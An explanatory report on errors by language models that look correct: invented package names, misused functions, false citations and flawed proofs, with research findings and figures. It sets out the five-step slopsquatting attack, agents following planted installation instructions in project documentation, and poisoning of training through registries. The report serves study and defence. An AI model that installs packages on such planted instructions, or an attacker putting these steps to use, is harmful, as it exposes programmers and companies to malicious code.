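# Errors that look correct in code, citations and proofs

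## What plausible errors are and how models come to make them

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. People use language models to write software, compile bibliographies and prove theorems. Some mistakes in that work, such as a misspelt word or an unclosed bracket, are easy to see. Others look just like correct work, so a reader who goes by appearance will accept them.

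Suppose a programmer asks a model for a script that checks the columns of a spreadsheet, and the script begins with `from csv_schema_tools import validate_rows`. The line is valid Python. The package name follows the usual style, lower case with underscores, and describes the job. But if no such package exists on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install shared code by name, the script stops at its first line. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, calls this kind of reference a "package hallucination".

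The second example comes from *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a published study of citations in computing-education research. It describes a reference whose listed authors are all prominent scholars in that field. These are real people who could plausibly have worked together, but they did not write the paper and published nothing together in 2023, the year in question.

The third example is a proof. In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash a research question about a probability distribution over random fields in three-dimensional space. The question was whether shifting every field by a fixed function produces a distribution equivalent to the original, meaning that both assign probability zero to the same events. The correct answer is no. In one run, the model's proof relied on the claim,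 presented as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", that the original distribution is equivalent to a simpler, well-understood one. That claim is false in three dimensions, but the rest of the proof follows correctly from it, in the right notation and a specialist's tone.

### Terms

The *surface form* of an output is everything a reader can judge from the output alone, such as its syntax, format, naming, tone and the layout of an argument. A *plausible error* is a wrong output whose surface form matches that of a correct one. A *hallucination* is output that states or names something that does not exist or is not so. The two categories overlap but are not the same. For example, a sorting function that silently drops the last item is a plausible error but not a hallucination, because it names nothing imaginary.

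An error is *visible* to a reviewer who would usually notice it in the time available and *hidden* from one who would usually miss it, so the same error can be visible to one reviewer and hidden from another. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Kalai would see at once that this is wrong. A stranger would have no reason to doubt it, though they could check it in a library catalogue in a few minutes.

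Experts in the subject can miss errors too. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 fabricated citations in papers that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted in 2025. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. They may have looked at the references and found nothing odd, or they may never have looked. The errors count as hidden in both cases, because reviewers with many papers and a deadline do not usually look up every entry.

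An *external check* tests an output against something outside it, such as a registry, a compiler, a bibliographic database or a proof checker (a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language). These checks can also be wrong. In a *false alarm*, the check rejects a correct output. For example, 26 of the names that Churilov's earlier analysis had counted as nonexistent packages were correct import statements, because a Python package can have one name in the registry and another in the code. In a *false acceptance*, the check passes a wrong output. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's citation checker compared authors' last names, so it accepted a reference that gave the mathematician D. C. Ravenel the initials J. H.

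### Form before facts

Language models do most of their learning during *pretraining*, in which a program adjusts a model's internal numbers so that it assigns higher probability to the text in a very large collection. The collection contains only examples of what people write, with no labels marking statements as true or false.

Some of what people write follows patterns. A closing bracket follows an opening one in millions of files, and a model that has learned this pattern can apply it to a new file. Other facts follow no pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the research paper, illustrates the difference with image recognition. Given enough labelled photographs, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it can't learn to work out a pet's birthday from its photograph, because one animal's birthday carries no information about another's.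 Similarly, a language model can learn the format of a date from examples, but it can't work out when a particular event happened from the dates of other, unrelated events.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, observed this order of learning in small models. They generated biographies of imaginary people, each with a birthdate, birthplace, university, major, employer and location. No attribute could be inferred from another, so a model had to store information about each person to get them right. Very early in training, the models matched the overall statistics and put dates and universities where they belonged. Performance then stalled at the level of an ideal predictor with no information about any individual. The models began to connect names with attributes only after this plateau, which lengthened almost in proportion to the number of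 people in the data. A model whose training stopped during the plateau would write fluent biographies with nearly every detail wrong. As soon as the models began to learn about individuals, they also made confident predictions about people who were absent from the training data.

These models were tiny and trained on artificial text, but work with somewhat larger ones suggests roughly how often a model may need to see a fact to learn it. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) mixed invented facts into the training text of models with 360 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about those facts rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off near 1,000.

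Commercial models show traces of the same pattern. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) asked three of them who wrote each of 9,108 scientific papers and found that invented names were less common for papers with more citations. The mix of invented names was also realistic. By a rough classification of surnames, Chinese names made up 16.2% of the real author names in the dataset and 17.3% of the invented ones. The models had learned the overall mix of author names far better than who wrote a given paper.

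In another experiment in the same study, Zhong and colleagues offered GPT-4o four complete author lists, and it chose the right one far more often than chance, even for papers with two citations or fewer. Accuracy fell when the wrong lists included a real collaborator of the first author, but it stayed well above chance. The model therefore held some information that it could not produce unaided, so missing knowledge only partly explains its errors. In the main experiment, the model also had to give names without access to search or the option to decline, so the results reflect its memory more than how a deployed assistant behaves.

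### Why good prediction still produces errors

Kalai and colleagues showed that models would make errors even if every sentence in their training data were true. Their argument connects generating text to a yes-or-no problem that looks easier.

Take a set of plausible statements and divide it into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. Now set a test in which half the items come from real, error-free text and the other half are random picks from E, and the task is to label each item valid or invalid. Any language model can do the labelling: look up the probability that the model assigns to a statement, and answer "valid" if it exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The theorem states that

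error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate when labelling) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ measures *miscalibration*, the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of real text those statements make up.

The proof covers the two kinds of labelling mistake. In the first, a false statement sits above the threshold. It has weight 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|, more than twice that weight. In the second, a valid statement sits below the threshold, so the labeller wrongly rejects it. If δ is small, the model must place about as much probability below the threshold as real text does. Valid statements can account for little of that probability, because there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to errors.

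Suppose there are 100 people, each mentioned equally often in text generally, and 365 possible birthdays. That makes 100 true statements and 36,400 false ones. The training sample includes 80 of the birthdays, which the model has stored perfectly. For the other 20 people, it gives every date equal probability. As a labeller, it rejects every statement about those 20 people. Its only mistakes are rejecting the 20 true ones, which make up 10% of the test, and δ is zero. By the theorem, the generation error rate is therefore at least 20% minus about 0.3 percentage points. The actual rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

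We expect δ to be small because pretraining minimises the average of −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model gives to a piece of training text x. If the statements above the threshold had too much or too little total probability, multiplying their probabilities by a common factor would reduce that average. Further training would therefore correct the imbalance, which means the errors come from doing the prediction task well.

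Nobody can count the facts missing from a model's training data, but a statistical method due to Alan Turing can estimate them. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses this method, in which the share of observations that have occurred exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the next sighting has about a 20% chance of being a new species. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

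The 20% is approximate because the 2025 paper subtracts 2/364 (in the case of birthdays), (35 + 6 ln N)/√N and δ from it, where N is the number of training examples. With δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum is roughly 18% for 100 million examples and below 8% for one million.

One-off facts indicate how much is missing from the training data, but they need not be the facts the model gets wrong. Kalai and Vempala described an algorithm that memorises every training fact and still hallucinates at close to the one-off rate, because to be calibrated it must devote a matching share of its output to statements outside the training data.

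Experiments support the direction of the effect, with complications. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple word-pair models on film records and varied how often each record recurred. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0 to 100%, false output rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration rose too, so false output could stay below the one-off share without violating the bound. They also deliberately worsened calibration by repeating some training examples. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40% in T5-Small, a small neural language model. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it.

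None of this makes hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that used a table of stored answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, though it would be very bad at predicting ordinary text. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, traced hallucination to the probability that a model places on statements absent from its training data, which is a simpler property than calibration. In their framework, a model that produces new statements will, with high probability, produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. The result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can produce correct sums that were not in its training data.

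The theory fits package names better than references. Whether anyone has registered a particular package name is close to an arbitrary fact, since it can't be inferred from naming conventions. In the later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that scholars list their publications in many places, so few should be one-off facts, yet invented references have been a prominent problem. They suggest that these errors arise instead because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

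The general theorem allows for this because it covers labelling mistakes of any origin, including those made by a model poorly suited to its task. Letter counting is a clear example. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", although the correct answer is not arbitrary. Such models process text in multi-letter chunks, and DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, gets the answer right. The false step in the proof is probably a similar error, since known mathematics determines whether it holds.

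### Training after pretraining

Developers train a pretrained model further before they release it. This further training could in principle remove the errors that pretraining leaves, but Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring rules that reward guessing hinder this. Two training methods matter most for code, citations and proofs.

The first is *preference training*, usually known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) traces to work by Christiano and colleagues and by Ziegler and colleagues. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and human raters pick the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a numerical score, and in the usual formulation the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a −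 b)), where a and b are the two scores. An answer that scores one point higher therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. The language model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely, commonly with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Some variants, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model on the comparisons directly. Both approaches train the language model on what raters preferred when they read the answers, with whatever time and tools they had.

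Training on *automatically checkable rewards* keeps the last stage but takes the score from a program. The program runs the model's code against tests, compares the final number in a solution with a stored answer, or passes a formal proof to a proof checker. The score is often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Developers can score very large numbers of attempts cheaply because they need neither a rater nor a learned model that predicts a rater's judgment. The method works only on tasks for which such a program exists, and the score reflects only what the program tests. For example, a comparison of final answers gives full marks to a solution that reaches the right number by a faulty argument.

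## Invented package names

A package is a bundle of code published for others to reuse. PyPI is the main *package registry* for Python, and npm is the one for JavaScript. In July 2026 PyPI had about 857,000 package names and npm about 4.2 million. A programmer installs a package with a command such as `pip install numpy`. The installer looks up that exact name in the registry, then downloads and installs the package with that name. A package can run its own code during installation, before the programmer uses it.

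If no package has the name, the installer reports an error and stops, so the mistake is obvious and the programmer loses a few minutes. The danger is that anyone with an email address can publish a package under almost any unused name, and neither registry reviews first uploads.

### How slopsquatting works

Attackers have long practised *typosquatting*, which means registering misspellings of popular package names and waiting for people to mistype. *Slopsquatting* does the same with names that language models tend to invent. Park, in *Slopsquatting*, a report for the security company Trend Micro, credits the word to Seth Larson. The attack has five steps:

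1. The attacker asks a model thousands of ordinary programming questions and collects the package names in its answers.
2. The attacker looks up each name in the registry and keeps the ones that do not exist.
3. The attacker publishes a malicious package under one of these names, preferably one that the model gives often.
4. A programmer somewhere else asks a similar question, and the model gives the same name.
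5. The programmer runs the install command. The name now exists, so the command succeeds and the attacker's code runs.

The attacker doesn't need to contact the programmer, break into the registry or tamper with the model. Registration is free, so the main cost is querying models. Churilov estimates that asking five models about 40,000 questions each cost $1,160. Registering the name also removes the error message that would have exposed it as invented.

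### The 2024 baseline

The attack depends on how often models invent names and whether they repeat them. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured both in *We Have a Package for You!* (2024). They tested 16 models and collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. About half of the prompts were questions from the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers took package names from the install commands in the answers. They also asked each model which packages its code required and which would suit the task. They then compared every name with a list of all packages in the relevant registry as of January 10, 2024.

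The models gave 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445, or 19.7%, were not on the lists. These included 205,474 distinct invented names. On average, the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, invented 5.2% of the packages they named, while the 13 open models invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%.

The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Names that always come back are the most useful to an attacker, because many people will receive them. A natural check, asking the model again to see whether the answer changes, also fails to catch these names.

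Models usually pick each piece of text partly at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. Higher temperatures produced more invented names. For the OpenAI models, the rate rose only slightly between temperatures 0 and 1 but sharply between 1 and 2, where GPT-3.5 reached 31.8%. Still, an invented name is often the model's most likely continuation. When the researchers excluded the less likely candidates, the rate rose slightly, by 1.16% on average.

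Few of the invented names appeared to be typos. Among the Python names, 13.4% were within two character changes of a real package name, while 48.6% were at least six changes away. Real JavaScript packages had the same names as 8.7% of the invented Python packages. Models mostly invented different names, and 81% of the distinct names each came from only one model.

### Five models in 2026

Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The figures here come from the study's fourth version, published in November 2026, which replaces all earlier numbers.

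| Model | Invented, % of package mentions | Answers with an invented name, % | Refusals, % | Python, % of mentions | JavaScript, % of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 2.34 | 1.27 | 4.38 | 2.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 2.75 | 18.77 | 5.13 | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 3.39 | 8.11 | 5.64 | 2.74 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 2.66 | 1.97 | 5.51 | 2.93 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 2.15 | 31.51 | 5.95 | 2.67 |

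In one answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended `@dbml/sql-to-dbml`, a tool for converting database descriptions, and gave an npm link for it, but no such package exists. The name is safe to print because the prefix `@dbml` already belongs to someone, so outsiders can't register packages under it.

The rates per mention, from 3.63% to 5.02%, are about the same as those of the commercial models in 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, is no longer far behind the others, though smaller open models may still be. The comparison over time is approximate because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements, whereas the 2024 researchers asked the models for lists of packages. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them, which would make their rates misleadingly low.

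The first two columns of figures measure different things. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and names 200 packages. Eight of the names are invented, and all eight are in the same two answers. The rate per mention is 8 out of 200, or 4%. The rate per generation, meaning per answer, is 2 out of 100, or 2%. A reader needs the rate per mention to assess a particular package name, and the rate per generation to estimate how many answers will contain an invented one.

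Refusals lower the rate per generation but don't affect the rate per mention, because a refusal counts as an answer but names no packages. Churilov counts an answer as a refusal if the model declined, returned no usable code, or gave an empty answer. This is why GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention and the lowest per generation. It gave fewer invented mentions than Claude Haiku 4.5 (982 against 1,098), but it also named far fewer packages (roughly 19,600 against 30,200). Without refusals, its rate per generation rises from 2.15% to about 3.1%, in the middle of the five models. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so its results may not reflect normal use.

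All five models invented package names more often in Python than in JavaScript, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points per mention. In 2024 JavaScript had the higher rate, at 21.3% compared with 15.8% for Python. Churilov suggests that npm names follow a more uniform style, which newer models have learned better. The change of method may also have contributed, because Churilov's table for matching Python import names to registry names covers only about 1,157 common cases. Any correct import missing from the table would count as an invention and raise only the Python figure.

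All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These are under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names in the study, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42%. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of all five models. Churilov suggests that tutorials and forum posts may be one cause, since these often use informal names for packages and every model developer trains on similar text.

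Attackers may be unable to register many of the 104 names. Four have a prefix that belongs to the organisation behind Ember, a JavaScript framework, and registries block some names. PyPI's security team and the security company Socket reviewed an earlier version of the list and found 53 names that an outsider could register. Churilov has not re-estimated that number for the current list.

### Checking whether a package exists

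A registry lookup is one of the simplest external checks because it only tests whether a name is in the registry, but it can still go wrong. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.62% to 6.10%, and the corrections in the fourth version lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

Corrections reduced the number of invented mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 1,394 to 1,098. The largest removed 189 mentions that were import names of real packages. Programmers install an image library called Pillow but write `import PIL` in their code, so looking up "PIL" in the registry doesn't show whether the import is correct. Another 51 mentions were of packages that already existed when the model named them but were missing from the lists, which dated from 2025. A further 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name, such as ones containing spaces. The last 12 were unresolved cases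 and a spelling variant.

An import name can still be an error in an install command, because the installer fetches whatever package has that name. Churilov therefore excused import names only if the models had never tried to install them. People make this mistake too. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) reports that the PyPI package `sklearn` gets about 1.7 million downloads a month from developers who want `scikit-learn`, which they import as `sklearn`. The `sklearn` package is harmless and directs them to the right one, but a different owner could have put any code there.

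The fourth version replaced the old lists with live lookups. Churilov queried PyPI through its two public interfaces, and npm through the registry itself and through deps.dev, a separate database of packages. A response code of 200 meant the package existed, and 404 meant it did not. Any other response, such as a timeout, left the name unresolved. Churilov repeated the lookups at least 12 hours later. A name counted as absent only if both methods returned 404 both times, so a temporary fault or an error in one service could not cause a real package to be counted as invented.

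Someone might have registered a name after the model invented it, so Churilov compared each existing package's creation date with the time of the model's answer. The model had been right if the package was older, but had invented the name if the package was newer. Of the 2,464 names that reached this stage, 2,257 still had no package, 161 belonged to older packages, 25 belonged to newer ones, and 21 remained unresolved.

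Even a careful lookup shows only that a package of that name exists. The package may do something quite different from what the model described, lack the function the code calls, or be malicious.

### When existence is no evidence of safety

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues rejected registry lookups as a defence because an attacker can publish a package under an invented name, which puts that name on the list of real packages and gets it past the filter. They considered a hand-picked list of trusted packages more effective but blunt, and someone would have to keep checking and updating it.

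The 25 later registrations that Churilov found amount to about 1% of the invented names over roughly six months. One contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and Churilov did not open the other 22, so more of them could be malicious. Researchers and defenders also register such names to keep attackers from using them.

The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the study began and that the registries had already found to be dangerous. Thirteen were npm names with harmless placeholders, which the registry puts up after removing a malicious package, so a simple lookup would report that these packages exist. The other ten were PyPI names whose packages no longer existed.

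Churilov was able to test whether publishing invented names attracts attackers because the list of names common to all five models was accidentally made public on April 30, 2026, and stayed public for six months. In that time, someone registered 1 of the 104 names on the current list and 24 of the 2,178 other invented names, about 1% of each group. This is only weak evidence that publication is harmless, because the main comparison, which used similar names from the two groups, could reliably detect a rise only if the rate went from 1% to at least about 10.5%.

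Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, report that lookups miss much more. They gave 300 prompts to a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and passed its failures to a larger one. Their detector first looked up each package on PyPI. If the package existed, a classifier judged whether it looked suspicious, mainly from how many maintainers it had and whether it linked to a GitHub repository. The detector raised 179 flags, 90 of them for packages that existed, so a lookup alone would have passed about half.

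The classifier looked for signs of neglect and did not inspect the code, so its flags do not show that attackers had registered half of the invented names. One name, `pil`, accounted for 36 of the 90 flags, and another flagged package was a Mozilla project. About a third of the prompts were also designed to make the model go wrong. Still, the result shows that looking up a package often does not establish that it is the one the programmer needs.

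Some defences use the registry to train the model, which creates a further risk. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) check each package name in a model's generated code against a copy of PyPI's index, then train the model to make names in the index more likely and other names less likely. In a DeepSeek coding model with 7 billion parameters, the share of invented names fell from 21.23% to 2.56% on reworded versions of the training prompts.

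The method relies on the registry as an *oracle*, a source of correct labels. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the lookup labels it as real and the training makes the model recommend it more often. The researchers call this *oracle poisoning*. Nothing in the training process would reveal it, because malicious and honest registrations receive the same label. The researchers advise developers to train on a copy of the registry audited for malicious packages.

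Churilov's figures suggest few invented names would be poisoned in this way, though a determined attacker would choose the names that models repeat most. Using an older copy of the registry would exclude recent attacks, but it would also misclassify new, legitimate packages as invented, which is one of the errors Churilov had to correct.

### Agents that search and install

The models answered from memory when these rates were measured. A *coding agent* is a model combined with software that lets it search the web, edit files and run commands, so it can look up a package before using it. But it can also install the wrong package before anyone reads the name.

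Park gave 100 web-development tasks to a set of models, then gave coding agents the ten tasks that had produced the most invented names. The agents invented about half as many names. An agent with added tools for web search and current documentation did better still, but it made some errors, including using JavaScript package names in Python projects. The halving probably overstates the benefit of using agents, because Park picked the tasks on which the models had done worst, and Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had found that many invented names do not recur on a second attempt, even without search.

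A related task gives stronger evidence that searching the web helps. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to download projects from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They gave it only each project's name, so it had to supply the owner's name to complete the address. When the agent searched the web first, 93.4% of 939 addresses were correct. When it did not, 99.1% of 442 were wrong. Most of the projects were recent, so the models could hardly have learned their owners' names in training. The agent skipped the search in 32% of cases, and whether it searched depended on the model and the wording of the request.

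Agents try to install packages that don't exist outside the laboratory too. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, found an invented npm name that had spread to 237 code repositories. According to Aikido, the name blended two real package names and first appeared among 47 AI-written *skills* (sets of instructions for agents). TechTarget's *Slopsquatting explained* reports that agents were still trying to install it every day until Eriksen registered the name. Models also invent names for skills. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) reports that some invented names recurred in up to 7.8 of 10 runs, and that the 500 most common names made up 57% of the invented recommendations in one experiment.

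Agents also pick up unregistered package names from websites. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes a study of 8,265 files that websites publish for language models to read, 120 of which referred to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of the names and uploaded packages that would send a signal when run. Within an hour, they received a signal from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed from other companies. The study shows that agents will install an unfamiliar package on a company's machines, but it doesn't measure how often models invent names, because these names came from the websites' own files.

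Most of an agent's work doesn't require adding a package. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 sets of changes that agents had proposed to public software projects. Only 345, or 1.3%, added a new package to the project's list of requirements. Those 345 added 2,128 packages in total, an average of about six each, because a few set up whole new projects. The count excludes packages that an agent installed while working but did not add to the list.

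A check before every installation would run whether or not the agent decided to search. Bagmar and Saraf found no such check in the four agent programs they tested, including Claude Code and Cursor's command-line agent. They planted bad installation instructions in the documentation of otherwise normal projects and asked the agents to set up the projects. The agents nearly always caught obvious misspellings, but they sometimes installed a package whose name differed from the real one only by a missing hyphen. They almost always followed instructions to download packages from an untrusted server. The same model could catch an attack in one program and install the package in another. When Bagmar and Saraf added an automatic check of each package's name, source and version before any of its code could run, it stopped most of the attacks.

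## Invented functions and code that runs but is wrong

A program can install the right packages and still call a function that none of them contains, or a real function that does the wrong job. Programmers have a range of external checks for such mistakes, from quick ones that need few resources to slow ones that need many.

The *parser*, at the bottom, tests whether the text follows the programming language's grammar. It rejects an unclosed bracket but accepts any well-formed call, even if the function doesn't exist. A *compiler* translates the program into a form a machine can run. In many languages it also checks that every name refers to something and that every function receives the types of value it expects, such as numbers or text. A *type checker* makes similar checks without translating the program. *Execution* shows whether the program crashes on a particular input. A *test* runs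 part of the program and compares the result with an expected one. In a shared project, a *maintainer* (someone responsible for the code) then reads the proposed change and decides whether to *merge* it into the project.

Models now rarely produce code that a parser rejects. According to *CodeTD* (2026), a study of ways to detect wrong code before running it, about 78% of incorrect programs contain logical errors, meaning the output is not what the prompt specified.

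### When an invented function comes to light

In a statically typed language such as Rust or Java, the compiler works out the type of every expression before the program runs. To do this for a function call, it must find the function's definition, which gives the types of its inputs and output. If there is no definition, the compiler stops with an error, even if the program would rarely reach that call.

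Python looks up a function only when the line that calls it executes, because a running program can add functions to a module or replace them. If a model invents a function in the code that handles a full disk, the program may work for months and fail only when a disk fills up. A type checker such as Mypy or Pyright can find the mistake earlier. It compares each call with *type stubs*, files that list a library's functions and the types of their inputs and outputs.

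Suppose a scientist has eight measurements, 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9, and asks a model for their sample standard deviation, a measure of spread. The model writes `statistics.std(data)`. The name is plausible because NumPy has a function called `std`, but Python's `statistics` module does not. The parser accepts the line, and the program fails when it reaches it. A type checker would have reported the missing function before the program ran.

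Now suppose the model writes `statistics.pstdev(data)` instead. This function exists, but it computes the standard deviation of a whole population, according to the documentation for Python's *statistics* module. The function for a sample is `stdev`. The eight measurements have a mean of 5, and their squared distances from it add up to 32. `pstdev` divides 32 by 8 and takes the square root, which gives 2.00. `stdev` divides by 7 instead and gives 2.14. Both functions take a list of numbers and return a number, so a type checker accepts either one, and the program runs and prints a believable answer.

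Whether a test catches this mistake depends on what it compares:

| Test | Result with `stdev` (correct) | Result with `pstdev` (wrong) | Catches the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight measurements give a positive number | 2.14 | 2.00 | No |
| The list 3, 3, 3 gives 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Doubling every measurement doubles the result | 4.28 | 4.00 | No |
| The eight measurements give 2.14 | 2.14 | 2.00 | Yes |
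| A list with one value causes an error | Error | 0 | Yes |

Even a test with an exact expected value can miss the mistake on a larger dataset, because with 1,000 measurements the two results differ by only 0.05%. A programmer might also run the faulty code and copy its output, 2.00, into the test as the expected value. The test would then pass until someone corrected the function.

Many tests that coding agents write check very little. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 changes to test files that five agents proposed in 2,807 public code repositories. In 80.2% of them, explicit checks of the result were weak or absent. A test without such a check still runs the code, so it would catch `std` but not `pstdev`. Some of the changes may have touched only part of a file that has proper checks elsewhere, so the share of finished test files with weak or absent checks may be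 lower.

### How often models invent or misuse functions

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 29 releases of three widely used Python libraries, PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. In one task, the model had to supply a library call that the researchers had removed from real GitHub code. They then checked each answer against a record of the functions in every release, which let them separate names that had never existed from real functions that were wrong for the task.

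When the models were wrong, they most often gave a real function from the right library that was not the one the code needed, so mistakes like `pstdev` were more common than mistakes like `std`. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the original programmer's choice, so some of the functions marked wrong may have worked.

Libraries also change, and a call that was correct in one release can be wrong in another. GPT-5.4, the top model in the study's overall ranking, averaged 92.0 out of 100 on functions that had stayed the same across releases and 86.4 on those that had changed. Qwen3.5 397B, the best open model tested, scored 80.2 and 68.9. When models had to list all of a function's inputs from memory, generally 6% to 14% of their answers matched a different release, and 7% to 42% matched no release at all. Some of the answers that matched no release could still work, because certain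 functions accept inputs that their definitions do not list.

Older and smaller models did worse in a study that ran complete programs. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, gave six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, Python tasks that required libraries. They report that 8.1% to 40% of responses used library features that do not exist, though their detailed results for three small open models range from 5.4% to 22.2%. They counted wrong data types as well as invented names. Unclear instructions caused about a third of the failures they inspected in two of the three benchmarks.

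Type checkers caught between 14% and 85% of these errors, depending on the model and benchmark. The researchers also read 600 failures to estimate the largest share that any tool of this kind could plausibly catch, which ranged from 48.5% to 77%. For example, the tools accepted a call that passed a list of pairs to a NumPy function that requires a one-dimensional list, because the type stubs did not record that requirement.

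Type checkers also raise false alarms. When Pyright checked GPT-4's programs for one benchmark, only 34% of those it flagged contained any error.

### What documentation and compiler feedback change

Models choose functions more accurately when the prompt includes a description of the function needed. When Cipollone and colleagues added the missing function's documentation to the prompt, with the name removed, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 percentage points. Adding the release number of the library the code used made no measurable difference, evidently because the models lacked enough information about individual releases to use it.

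When a function has changed recently, giving the model its documentation helps more than only describing the change. In *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026), the share of programs that ran was 57.42% higher when prompts included documentation than when they only described the update. One program in the study tried to use a SciPy integration method called `genz-malek`, but the method's real name is `genz-malik`.

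A coding agent can look up documentation, but Cipollone and colleagues argue that it does so only when it detects a gap in its knowledge. A model with outdated information about a function may not detect the gap, and if the old call still runs, no error message will prompt a search.

Looking up the functions in generated code is a better check than comparing the code with a correct example. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) reports that common measures of similarity between programs often give high scores to incorrect code. A checker that used the library's documentation did better, and it raised fewer false alarms than language models acting as judges.

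Compilers give much more specific feedback. In *Generative Compilation*, Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on two kinds of Rust task, chosen because they often produce compiler errors. Without feedback, an average of 65.9% of outputs failed to compile. When the models were shown the compiler's messages and allowed to retry up to 15 or 20 times, the failure rate fell to 20.7%.

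They reduced it further, to 13.1%, by checking the code while the model was still writing it. A small program completes the unfinished code with closing brackets and placeholder values so that the ordinary Rust compiler can check it. If the compiler finds an error, the model receives the error message and starts again. This method typically reported an error 3 lines after it occurred, compared with 89 lines when the compiler ran only on the whole file, so the model wrote less code that built on the mistake.

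The table gives the results for three models that translated programs from C to Rust. The last column is the difference between the two before it.

| Model | Compiler feedback | Compiles, % | Passes tests, % | Compiles but fails tests, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | 48.2 | 32.0 | 16.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | After writing | 92.5 | 61.0 | 31.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | During and after writing | 97.4 | 62.3 | 35.1 |
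| GPT 5.3 Codex | None | 53.9 | 35.5 | 18.4 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | After writing | 96.1 | 61.0 | 35.1 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | During and after writing | 98.2 | 61.8 | 36.4 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | None | 34.2 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | After writing | 61.4 | 39.9 | 21.5 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | During and after writing | 89.0 | 53.9 | 35.1 |

Feedback roughly doubled the number of programs that passed the tests, but about a third of the programs that compiled failed their tests with or without it. Someone who treated successful compilation as a sign of correctness would have accepted more wrong programs from the system with feedback, because more of its programs compiled.

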